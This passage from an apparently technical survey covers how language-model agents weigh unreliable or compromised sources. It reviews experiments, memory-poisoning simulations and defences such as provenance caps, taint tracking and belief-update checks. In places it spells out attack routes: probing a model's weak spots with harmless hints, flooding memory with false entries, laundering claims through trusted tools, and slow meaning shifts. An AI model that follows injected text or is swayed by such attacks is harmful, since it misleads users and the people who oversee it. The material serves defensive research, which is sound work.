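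The agent can't protect itself by ignoring qualifications, because some of them matter. Suppose the registry's entry truthfully adds that the maintainers tested the fix only on Linux. A user who runs Linux can disregard this, but a user who runs Windows has good reason to test version 4.2 before removing the firewall rule.

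## How far current models discount unreliable sources

After the alarm in the running example, the agent's credence in the fix should fall from 0.95 to 0.60. Several studies from 2026 give evidence on whether language models adjust their beliefs this way. The results vary widely between models, so it matters which model each study tested.

### What a fair test needs

A model that assigns the fix a probability of 0.60 may still answer "yes" every time, so its answer alone doesn't show how far a warning moved it. A researcher has to measure the probability the model assigns to the fix before and after it sees the page. The model needs some way to learn how reliable the source is, such as a stated accuracy or a record of past reports. The researcher also needs a norm, which is a calculation of how far a source of that reliability should move the model from its starting probability. Without a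 norm, a researcher could wrongly count every change of answer as a mistake, because a model that is guessing should defer to a source that is usually right.

### The shift that Bayes's rule requires

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran a test that meets these conditions. They gave small models exam-style questions with four options. Each model answered each question at least 200 times, reasoning first each time. The share of runs in which it chose an option was taken as its probability for that option. They then added a statement that an independent predictor had picked a particular option, along with how often the predictor is right.

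Let r be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose that when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong options at random. Then:

probability that it names an option if that option is correct = r

probability that it names an option if that option is wrong = (1 − r)/3

The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second, and its logarithm is the shift in log-odds that Bayes's rule requires:

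required shift = log(3r/(1 − r))

Here r is the predictor's chance of being right, as in Olsson's model, rather than its chance of being a perfect source, as in the Bovens–Hartmann model. At r = 25% the required shift is zero, because the predictor does no better than guessing among four options. Below 25% the shift is negative, because the predictor is right less often than guessing would be. The required shift doesn't depend on what the model believed beforehand.

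The table compares it with the average shifts of the two models that took this test. The last two columns, calculated by inverting the formula, show how accurate the predictor would have to be to justify each model's shift.

| Stated accuracy | Required shift | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B | Accuracy that would justify Qwen's shift | Accuracy that would justify Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
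| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 | 71% | 65% |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 | 81% | 60% |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 | 83% | 62% |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 | 86% | 63% |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 | 90% | 64% |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 | 95% | 69% |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 | 96% | 73% |

Qwen and Gemma both moved towards the option the predictor named, even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right. As the predictor's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the shift in log-odds should grow by 5.89, but it grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. If a model starts by giving the named option a probability of 0.5, a predictor that is right 5% of the time should lower that to 0.14, but Qwen's average shift would raise it to 0.93.

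Qwen's response to a predictor with 95% accuracy was almost exactly right, so a test with only good predictors would have revealed no problem. Gemma gave too much weight to bad predictors and too little to good ones.

Both models could lower an option's log-odds when the text rejected it outright. Saying that a professor thought the answer was *not* that option lowered them by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A stated accuracy of 5% also implies that the source's answer is probably wrong, but the model has to infer this.

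### Malicious sources and distrusted documents

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues added a third model, SmolLM3 3B, and attributed the hints to a professor, a friend or a dog without saying how accurate each was. A professor's opinion raised the log-odds of the named option by 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma, and a dog's raised them by 2.40 and 2.08. When they replaced the dog with "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds still rose by about 0.44 on average in both models, enough to raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.61.

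An attacker who knows the right answer and wants to mislead would name a wrong one, and an attacker who doesn't know it would provide no information. The shift toward the answer the attacker names should therefore be zero or negative. One justification for the models' behavior is that the prompt reports what the malicious actor "thinks", and a liar's private opinion can be informative.

The effect also varied widely around the average, and on some questions probability moved away from the named option. Models tended to follow the malicious actor on the same questions where they readily followed ordinary hints. Among Qwen's questions with a wrong hint, the researchers selected the 20% on which a friend's opinion had moved it most. On these, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a random selection. An attacker could therefore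 look for a model's weak spots by trying harmless suggestions.

The experiment closest to the wiki example put the hint inside a mock document retrieved from a question-and-answer site. This made Gemma shift more toward the dog's opinion, by 3.18 instead of 1.91. Some runs added a warning just before the document that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. With that warning, the professor's shift fell from 3.60 to 2.06 in Gemma and from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen. The dog's fell from 3.18 to 1.63 in Gemma and from 2.01 to 0.99 in Qwen. Even the smallest remaining shift would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, although the model had been told not to rely on the hint.

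Training may partly explain why models follow unreliable sources. Guo and colleagues taught a tiny model that one source was informative and another was worthless, then rewarded it for agreeing with either. It became much more likely to follow the worthless source, though it still relied more on the informative one. Training a model to please users might accidentally have the same effect, but the researchers don't claim to have shown that this happened to Qwen or Gemma.

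All three models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters, which is very small by late-2026 standards. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

### Stated accuracy in larger models

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, studied a similar question in four larger models. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, without extended reasoning. Among the questions a model got right with no hint, they counted how often it switched to a wrong option once a hint named that option. The table gives these rates in percent.

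| Model | Right with no hint | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% | Source right 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.4 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 37.0 |

The questions had different numbers of options, so the four-option norm doesn't apply directly. With k options, the likelihood ratio is (k − 1)r/(1 − r). Raising r from 20% to 90% multiplies this by 36 whatever k is, so a model that believed the figures would switch far more often in the 90% column. Gemma showed this pattern, and Claude showed it to a lesser degree. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly distinguished between the three sources.

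High figures in the 90% column aren't necessarily errors, because the model didn't know that the hint was wrong. Qwen's 27.3% for a source that is usually wrong is harder to justify. GPT-5.4 got only 46% of the questions right unaided, so a source that is right 90% of the time should have changed many more of its answers, unless it was much surer of the ones it had right. Its low rates look like steadiness but may partly reflect a failure to use useful information.

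Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often a model switches to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence. The smallest figures, such as Claude's 2.6% and 2.1%, could therefore be noise.

All four models switched more often for a source described as "a subject expert" than for one with a stated accuracy of 90%, even though anyone can write that label on a wiki.

Gemma 4 31B responded to stated accuracy more strongly than the other three models. In a separate test by Guo and colleagues, its small relative Gemma 4 E2B barely responded. The tests differ too much for a clean comparison, but the contrast is a good reason not to apply the small models' figures to large ones.

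### Websites with known reputations

Web pages don't usually come with an accuracy figure, so an agent has to rely on what it knows about the site. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this with 132 real news sites and published ratings of their reliability. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the value of an economic indicator for a country in a given year. Then they told it that one of the sites gave a different answer and asked the question again. The site's answer was either the true value or a third, half, double or triple that value.

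The study included about 670,000 trials on 13 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and 4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and 4.1-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, Mixtral 8x7B, and Qwen2.5 in its 7B and 14B sizes. The newest models date from 2025.

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the rank correlation between how far a site moved a model's beliefs and how reliable the site was. It would be 1 if models always moved further for more reliable sites and 0 if reliability made no difference. Across all models it was 0.03, and the highest for any single model was 0.06. The correlation with a site's popularity was 0.07, about twice as strong but still weak.

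Because the answers differ greatly in size from question to question, this correlation could hide some sensitivity to reliability. But in pairs of trials with the same question and the same false figure, attributed to different sites, models moved further for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, counting ties as half. For two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, it made no difference whether the prompt presented the figure as a user's remark, a verified search result or a retrieved snippet.

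A model could fail this test because it misjudges the sites or because it doesn't use its judgements. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site's reliability before answering. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, so the models had a moderate sense of which sites were reliable. How far the models moved had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. Both steps lose information, and even with this prompt, movement had a correlation of only 0.09 with published reliability.

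Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and resisting false ones, but no better at telling good sites from bad. GPT-5 had the best score for truth, but its reliability score of 0.032 was close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.026. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a figure is plausible, whereas judging a site takes knowledge of that site, which training may not supply or keep up to date. This can only be part of the explanation, because in their results models also fail to act on the judgements they do make.

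The correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when the prompt first asked for a reliability rating. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating and told models to weight evidence by reliability also raised it, but models then updated too much in general and abandoned more correct answers. Asking models to first consider whether their original answer was correct led them to keep more correct answers.

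The models also used outside figures best on the kinds of question they already answered well. An agent usually searches because it doesn't know the answer, so it is likely to judge sources worst on the questions where it relies on them most.

### Recognizing the better source without following it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether a model favors the more reliable source when the prompt includes each source's record, so missing knowledge of those records could not explain a failure to do so. In its fictional scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact. One was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In separate requests, the researchers asked the model which observer had the better record and which account it supported. They then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the model's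 choices changed. A score of 100 means that its choice always switched to follow the better record.

The table covers the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last column shows how much choices changed when the same reports appeared in a different order, which shouldn't matter.

| Model | Identified the better source (%) | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of text order, in either direction (points) |
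|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2 | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8 | 0.4 | 39.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.8 | 4.7 | 14.0 |
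| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

(The thirteenth model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave too few valid answers to measure.)

GPT-5.4 and the three 27B Qwen models almost always identified the more reliable source but hardly used that information. GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record, and Kimi-K2.6 and Grok 4.3 usually did. No generalization about whether models take reliability into account fits all seven.

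Zhang and colleagues don't treat 100 as the correct score, because a scenario can contain other reasons to prefer one account. A forced choice can also hide a change in credence. If a model takes the records at face value, the seven-in-eight observer has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the other a ratio of 1. A model whose other reasons favoured one account by more than 7 to 1 would keep choosing it after the swap, but with lower credence. Such reasons are hard to identify for the Qwen models, though. Qwen3.5-27B's choices depended far more on the order of the text than on the observers' records.

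GPT-5.4 took provenance into account but neglected track records. Its choices changed by 70.2 points depending on whether reports came from separate pieces of evidence or a shared one. The audit by Ravikiran and Vohra, a quite different test, also found that stated accuracy had almost no effect on the model.

Prompting changed the results considerably for two of the three Qwen models tested this way. Restating facts already in the prompt, including the records, just before the question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts in an orderly list added little, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64.4 and 65.0 points, respectively. These two larger models therefore already had the relevant information but needed prompting to use it. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B,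 the effect never exceeded 0.6 points under any of these prompts.

### Trust that depends on the subject

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, also put track records in the prompt and got a very different result from one of the same models. In a fictional village, two people forecast the river's level each week. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Guan measured how much more credence a model gave a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

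If both outcomes start out equally likely, a new river forecast from the better forecaster should raise the credence to 0.9, while one from the other forecaster should leave it at 0.5, a difference of about 40 points. The difference was 41.1 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 37.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to 30 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, 19.3 for GPT-5 and 15.5 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Qwen3.5-27B responded almost perfectly to a track record in Guan's prompts but ignored one in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Guan's prompts contain little besides the record and the claim, and they ask for a number. The scenarios with two observers contain several competing cues and force a choice. It makes little sense to ask how much this model trusts a good source without saying what else is in the context.

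Guan mainly wanted to know how far a good record carries over to other subjects. The forecasters then endorsed explanations of events in the village, such as that goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground had caused a summer fever. Five of the six models trusted the better forecaster more on natural causes, by 18.2 to 30.3 points, but little more on spiritual ones, where the difference was at most 5.8 points. Llama did not extend the better forecaster's record to either kind of cause.

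Low starting belief does not seem to fully explain this gap. The models gave spiritual claims a credence of 7% or less when nobody endorsed them, but the better forecaster's endorsement would raise a credence from 5% to 32% if the forecaster's record carried over in full. When Guan set the test in a village where spirits exist, the starting credences rose to between 26% and 63%, and the gap remained in Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. It disappeared in Qwen, which had originally put spiritual claims at zero, where no endorsement could move them.

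It often makes sense to trust a source on some subjects but not others, as when an agent uses a wiki for installation instructions but not for security decisions. The models' trust also depended on how a source claimed to know things. When the better forecaster credited the forecasts to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, every model gave less weight to that person's claims about natural causes, even though the forecasting record was the same. These results suggest that a warning may have more effect if it explains what was compromised than if it only gives the source a lower score.

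### Hearsay and newer models

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested more recent models on hearsay. It described an everyday situation and asked for the probability of a statement about it. The prompt then added one sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced half the time with "Here is something else you learned" and half with "Someone said that".

Jhang tested thirteen models in fifteen set-ups: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 31B and 26B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, Xing4.0-29B and OLMo-2-7B. When a sentence was presented as something the model had "learned", the average probability moved 16.1 to 28.9 points in the right direction. Attributing the sentence to an unnamed person reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in thirteen of the fifteen set-ups, including all those with GPT-6.1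 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B.

So these newer models do give hearsay less weight. We don't know whether they reduce it by the right amount, because people labelled only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. Part of the reduction also arose because hearsay moved the probability in the wrong direction more often in the seven set-ups that included the three models just named. A model that moves the probability the wrong way may be treating a doubtful report as evidence for the opposite, which confuses an undercutting defeater with a rebutting one.

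### Would an agent behave the same way?

A model may not believe the stated accuracy, since it could reasonably doubt that a user would pass on advice that is never right. But if the alternative is that the "0% accurate" label is false and the predictor is always right, the model would have to put the chance of that at 71% to justify Qwen 3.5 2B's shift. Disbelief is also a poor explanation for the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose prompts gave the sources' records and whose models could identify the better source.

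A number alone may still be a weak way to warn a model about a source, since critical descriptions of the source worked well in Schlichtkrull's experiment. Strong models can probably do the arithmetic, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did for Shao and colleagues' correlated reports, but it is unclear whether they do it unprompted.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) used a navigation task, which is closer to working through a task than answering a quiz with a hint attached. The model moved through a map one step at a time to reach the highest reward. In one condition, the prompt listed every connection and reward, so the model could work out the route itself. A second condition added a suggested route that led to a smaller reward. Because the model already had the full map, the suggestion gave it no further evidence about which route was best.

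The bad suggestion still lowered success. Command A reached the goal in 136 of 192 attempts without the suggestion and in 100 with it, and GPT-4.1-mini fell from 153 to 127. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran out of space in most of its answers, so its results are not very informative. Success fell only on maps where the bad route diverged from the good one at the first step, by 44.8 percentage points for Command A and 34.4 for GPT-4.1-mini. When the two routes began the same way, the bad suggestion slightly improved success. These are older models, and nobody told them how reliable the suggestion was. The experiment shows that bad advice can override better information in a multi-step task, but it doesn't measure how far models discount sources they know to be unreliable.

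The most important difference from the wiki example is timing. In these studies, the model gets information about the source's reliability before the claim or in the same prompt, whereas an agent often gets it after forming a belief and acting on it. Park and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a late warning, but it withdrew evidence entirely instead of reducing its weight.

A simple, direct test could be to give one copy of a model the warning and then the wiki page, give another copy the page and then the warning, and ask both how likely it is that 4.2 fixes the flaw. The two copies have the same information, so their answers should match. If the copy that read the page first is more confident, the gap measures how much of its original belief remained after the warning. The researcher doesn't need to know the right credence to measure this.

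## Building source discounting into agents

A developer who wants an agent to discount the wiki after the alarm can leave the discounting to the model, or store the agent's beliefs outside the model and have a program adjust them. A model can work out what a warning means, for instance that a break-in affecting only the comment box is little reason to doubt the article. But it makes that judgement in the same context as the attacker's text, and as the last section showed, models differ widely in how they use a source's record. A program applies the same arithmetic every time, and no planted sentence can change that arithmetic. However, somebody has to supply its numbers, and it can use only the information the developer designed it to record.

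### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developers and users. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have "No Authority", so the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone higher up has delegated authority to them. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command. It governs which instructions apply, so an agent following it should not obey the hidden line on the wiki, but would still have to work out whether version 4.2 fixes the flaw.

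One example in the rules is close to the wiki case. A user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki page, which an attacker has altered to include directives to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access alongside legitimate content. In the response that OpenAI approves, the assistant points out these directives, warns that the page may be compromised and asks the user to confirm before it changes anything. It also describes the rest of the page as "standard security policy updates". This would stop the dangerous commands, but the assistant might well miss a single fact that an attacker had changed in the standard-looking part.

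The same rules require the assistant to assess both a tool and the particular site or service the tool contacts. They also favour reversible actions and a record of how to undo them. If a warning arrives late, an agent that noted which firewall rule it removed has a record of what to restore.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that its model, Claude, should use judgement about tool results, documents and search results. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This trust in established tools is much like the default trust that non-reductionists defend. Claude should treat instructions inside such material as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, for example, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should take into account that the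 email contains them. This rule correctly treats the hidden line as evidence about the wiki page. When Claude directs other copies of itself, it should treat their reports like other tool results, so a copy that has read the wiki has no authority to give the controlling copy orders.

These passages let the model decide how much to discount a source. Anthropic may also give Claude guidelines on subjects such as tool integrations, so the constitution isn't the full set of rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect its own document, so published rules are better evidence of what developers want than of what their models do.

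### Training a model to use a track record

Training could make the model's judgement more dependable. Park and colleagues found that training on withdrawn evidence carried over poorly to new tasks. *Epistemic Context Learning* instead trains models to use a partner's past answers to judge how much to trust it.

The researchers first showed that ordinary training doesn't teach source discounting. They gave small models two simulated peers' answers to five earlier questions and the current one, with one peer always right and the other always wrong. They then rewarded the models for correct final answers. When the peers also showed their reasoning, one model, Qwen 2.5-3B, reached 86.5% on both mathematics and coding.

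To test whether Qwen was using the peers' records, the researchers switched the peers so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the records should have done far worse, but Qwen's accuracy fell only to 81.1% in mathematics and rose to 89.2% in coding. It had therefore mostly learned to compare the current answers. When both peers were wrong, it scored 48.7% in mathematics and 32.4% in coding.

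Their solution splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the past answers and writes a profile of each peer, ending with the name of the most reliable one. In the second, it sees the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the past answers. The researchers reward the first stage for naming the right peer and the second for answering correctly. With this method, Qwen reached 100% on both tasks when the peers showed their reasoning.

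When the researchers rewarded the model for naming the right peer without this separation, its mathematics score with answers alone fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because it guessed which peer was reliable from the current answers. Keeping the newest message out of the first stage should also protect an agent, since text in that message can't influence the agent's view of its author, although text planted in an earlier message still could.

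Larger models did better with the two stages even without extra training. In one test, a single honest peer competed with three that had inserted small errors into their reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash went from 87.5% to 97.5% on 40 hard science questions, a gain of four questions, when it saw only the peers' answers.

Once a model relies on records, switching the peers badly hurts its accuracy, which fell by more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. This drop confirms that the method works as intended and gives some idea of what an attacker gains by taking over a trusted peer. *Epistemic Context Learning* acknowledges the risk from historically reliable peers that "later fail or become compromised". A wiki with years of accurate pages poses the same risk.

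### A probability for every fact

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) builds the discounting into a memory system called Nous. For each attribute of each thing in its memory, Nous stores a probability distribution over the possible values. A person's employer might be Sarvam AI with probability 0.87, Google with probability 0.08, and "unknown" with probability 0.05. In the running example, the attribute would be whether 4.2 fixes the flaw, and the values would be "fixed" and "not fixed".

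When a new claim arrives, a language model extracts the thing, the attribute and the value, and Nous updates the distribution by Bayes's rule. Let r be the claim's reliability and n the number of possible values:

probability of the claim if its value is correct = r

probability of the claim if some other value is correct = (1 − r)/(n − 1)

With two values, the likelihood ratio is r/(1 − r), the same as in Olsson's model with r in place of the mean trust M. A wiki with r = 0.95 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 19, and "fixed in 4.2" raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.95, as before. Nous also logs the time of each update, the distribution before and after it, and the supporting text.

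The updating achieves little if every claim is equally reliable. Singh replaced it with a rule that keeps the latest value and compared the two on 385 questions about long conversations. With the simpler rule, a strict score based on matching words fell from 36.8 to 36.3, and a more lenient score given by a language model rose from 69.6 to 72.5. There was little to weigh because the conversations seldom contained contradictory claims of different quality.

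Singh then had the extracting model estimate each claim's reliability from its wording, so "confirmed" raised the estimate and "maybe" lowered it. Singh tested this on 60 invented scenarios in which people made conflicting statements. In the four types of scenario where confident people tended to be right, Nous gave the correct current value every time. Keeping the latest value was correct 67% of the time, and a language model that read all the statements in order was correct 90% of the time. Nous was always wrong in a fifth type, where the false statements were confident and the true ones hesitant.

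### Capping trust by provenance

An attacker can easily create that fifth type of scenario by writing confidently. False claims phrased like "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" received an average reliability of 0.96, while hesitant versions received 0.25. Singh wrote both the claims and the extractor, so this doesn't show that any product on the market would rate confident false claims as highly reliable, but whoever writes a claim can control a trust score that depends on its wording.

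Nous therefore sets a ceiling on trust according to where the claim came from:

r = the lower of the provenance score and the content score

Hesitant wording can lower r below the ceiling, but confident wording can't raise r above it. In a simulation, Singh established a true belief with four trusted entries, then added false entries from a channel with a provenance score of 0.2. The table shows the percentage of 400 trials in which the false value won for each combination.

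| How the memory decides | 1 false entry | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the latest value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Follows the majority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bayesian, reliability from wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bayesian, capped by provenance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack succeeded every time when the false entries had the same provenance score as the true ones. Bayes's rule therefore protects an agent only if false entries get lower scores.

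Singh found that at scores up to 0.5, the cap works against any number of false entries, but that it fails above about 0.55. At 0.5 the likelihood ratio is 1, so even a million entries change nothing. At 0.55 the ratio is 1.22, and Nous multiplies the ratios as though every entry were independent, so many false entries can produce a large combined ratio. If the four true entries each have a reliability of 0.9 (an assumed figure), their combined ratio is 9⁴, or 6,561, and 44 false entries at 0.55 are enough to outweigh them.

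When a channel's score is below 0.5, Nous counts each entry against the value it asserts. A flood of false claims is then harmless, but only because Nous treats the channel as systematically wrong, and the same treatment makes true claims harmful. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a score of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios. With two possible values, a correction at 0.3 has a likelihood ratio of 0.43, so it strengthens the mistake it was meant to correct.

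After the alarm, the right r for the wiki page is 0.6, because Nous uses reliability in Olsson's sense. A developer who enters 0.6 will get the right answer for one entry, but that score is also high enough for a flood of entries to succeed. A score low enough to stop the flood would set the credence in the fix too low. Since no single score handles both cases, the system has to recognize that the fifty entries are copies of one.

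The limit of 0.5 also seems to apply only to facts with two possible values. If the question is which of ten versions fixed the flaw, the same formula makes a claim evidence for the version it names whenever r is above 0.1. An entry from a channel scored at 0.2 then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 against each alternative, and twenty-two such entries naming the same wrong version would outweigh four true ones scored at 0.9. A developer who relied on the published threshold could be badly misled on any question with more than two possible answers.

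All the tests were synthetic. Most were simulations of the belief update alone, and the most realistic was a small coding assistant working on a single software project. The tests supplied the provenance scores in advance, so no system had to work out that a particular wiki deserved a score of 0.2. Setting the scores may be the hardest part of using such a system, since a wiki that deserved 0.9 last month may have been broken into since.

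### Following data through trusted tools

A provenance cap also fails if false content arrives through something the system trusts. Suppose a summarizing tool with a provenance score of 0.9 reads the wiki and reports that 4.2 fixes the flaw. If Nous scores the report by the tool that delivered it, the wiki's claim now has a cap of 0.9. In Singh's tests, routing false claims through a trusted tool brought the attack's success rate back to 100%.

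The standard remedy is taint tracking, in which the system labels untrusted data when it arrives and passes the label on to everything computed from that data. A summary then gets the lowest score among its inputs, so the tool's report on the wiki gets 0.2. When the tests included such labels, the success rate returned to 0%. Singh considers this a design requirement but hasn't built a general mechanism for it.

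Source discounting is hard to build into agents because a language model mixes its inputs. In an ordinary program, a developer can trace a value from variable to variable, but a model's output may depend on anything in its context. *SoK*, a systematic survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), lists as an open problem how to prove that an output token relies on a particular input token.

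A cautious system could label everything the model writes after reading the wiki as suspect. That would catch the misled agent's note dismissing the exploit report, even though the note contained none of the attacker's words. But it would also discount an accurate summary of the release notes because the agent had read the wiki first. If an agent read one doubtful page in the morning, everything it wrote for the rest of the day would be labeled suspect. Giving each source to a separate copy of the model would keep the labels separate, but only until one copy has to combine the results.

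### Propose, verify and commit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, address the problem of copies. In their system, EB-MAS, a language model can propose a change to a stored belief, but a program decides whether to make it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Propose. The model reads the incoming message and extracts a claim, the passages that support it and the change it would make to the stored belief. It also estimates how hard the message is pushing, based on cues such as urgency, emotional language, appeals to authority and repetition without support.
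2. Verify. The program checks identifiers, timestamps, signatures and memory origins, and traces each source back to where its information began. Sources with the same origin count as one shared line of evidence. If the records are missing or contradictory, an important change has to wait for further checks.
3. Commit. The program accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it. A claim on hold can't affect actions or spread to other agents.

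A formula limits how far a single message can move a belief in either direction:

largest change allowed = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − influence risk)

Here Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the system's uncertainty about the claim, and η is a constant that the developer chooses. Suppose η = 0.5, and the agent reads an insistent page with Q = 0.4, u = 0.5 and an influence risk of 0.6. The page can move the belief by at most 0.04. A patient attacker could send many such messages, so the program also compares the total change over time with the total evidence.

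In a four-round test, GPT-4o-mini decided whether to authorize each change, and a defence then determined whether it was stored. The attacks used several sources that shared one origin, repeated persuasion, gradual shifts in meaning by a trusted source, and small steps that added up to more than the evidence justified.

| Defence | Unsafe changes stored (of 240) | Good changes wrongly blocked (of 219) |
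|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of approved origins | 24 | 0 |
| Trained provenance classifier | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without the checks on origin and total change | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

The approved list and the classifier each stopped most attacks. All 20 of the classifier's failures involved a trusted source that changed its meaning gradually, which is hard to catch one message at a time. The full system stored no unsafe changes in 240 cases, though the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

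These results are encouraging, but the attacks were close to the ones the checks were designed to stop. Li and colleagues removed the two checks together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributes. They leave attacks that forge provenance or corrupt registries for future experiments, and an attacker who knew about the system would presumably try those first. The corrections they describe among the good changes came from trusted sources, so the test doesn't measure the problem Singh found when true corrections arrive through a doubtful channel. A model also still fills in the proposal, so the program, like the restricted judge discussed earlier, will produce the wrong result if that model records an exploit report about 4.2 as a report about 4.1.

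The same approach showed a clearer tradeoff in another test, which used 1,013 deceptive requests that included images. One setting let through unsafe responses to 6.7% of the requests and blocked 3.0% of harmless cases. A stricter setting let through unsafe responses to 1.8% of the requests but blocked 18.7% of harmless cases.

The limit on changes may also interfere with a genuine warning. Suppose the maintainers announce that somebody has broken into the wiki, and the agent's belief in the fix should fall from 0.95 to 0.60. The announcement is well supported (Q = 0.9), but the model gives it an influence risk of 0.2 because it is urgent and comes from people in authority. With u and η both at 0.5, the largest change allowed is 0.18, so the belief only falls to 0.77. A larger η would allow the full correction, but it would also give an attacker more influence. The factor 1 − u also seems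 to have the wrong effect, because it lets an uncertain agent change its mind less than a sure one, even though an agent that knows little usually has the most to learn from a good report.

### A score for deciding whether to act

Shi and colleagues propose a "belief trust score", which controls what the agent does instead of revising what it believes:

belief trust score = provenance × certainty × consistency

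Each factor lies between 0 and 1. Provenance is highest for the user and the system prompt, lower for internal documents, lower still for the open internet, and lowest for unverified outside material. Certainty is the model's confidence in its own output, and consistency falls if repeated attempts at the same question give contradictory answers. The system multiplies this score by a score for the plan's trustworthiness, then divides the result by the risk of the action. If the ratio is high enough, the agent proceeds. If it is marginal, the agent asks the user, and if it is low, the system blocks the action.

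In one example, an advertisement contains hidden instructions for the agent to transfer money. Shi and colleagues give the web page a provenance score of 0.1 and the reading of the text a certainty of 0.9, which multiply to a belief trust score of 0.09. They set trust in the plan at 0.3 and the risk at 1.0, so the ratio of trust to risk is 0.027, far below their threshold of 1.5.

The evaluation by Shi and colleagues consists of this example and one other, with numbers they assigned themselves, so it doesn't test the score. The formula is also weak against poisoned pages, because a clear, well-written falsehood can leave a model both certain and consistent. The formula then has to rely almost entirely on provenance. Ranking internal documents above the open internet wouldn't help in OpenAI's example, where the compromised page is on the company's own wiki.

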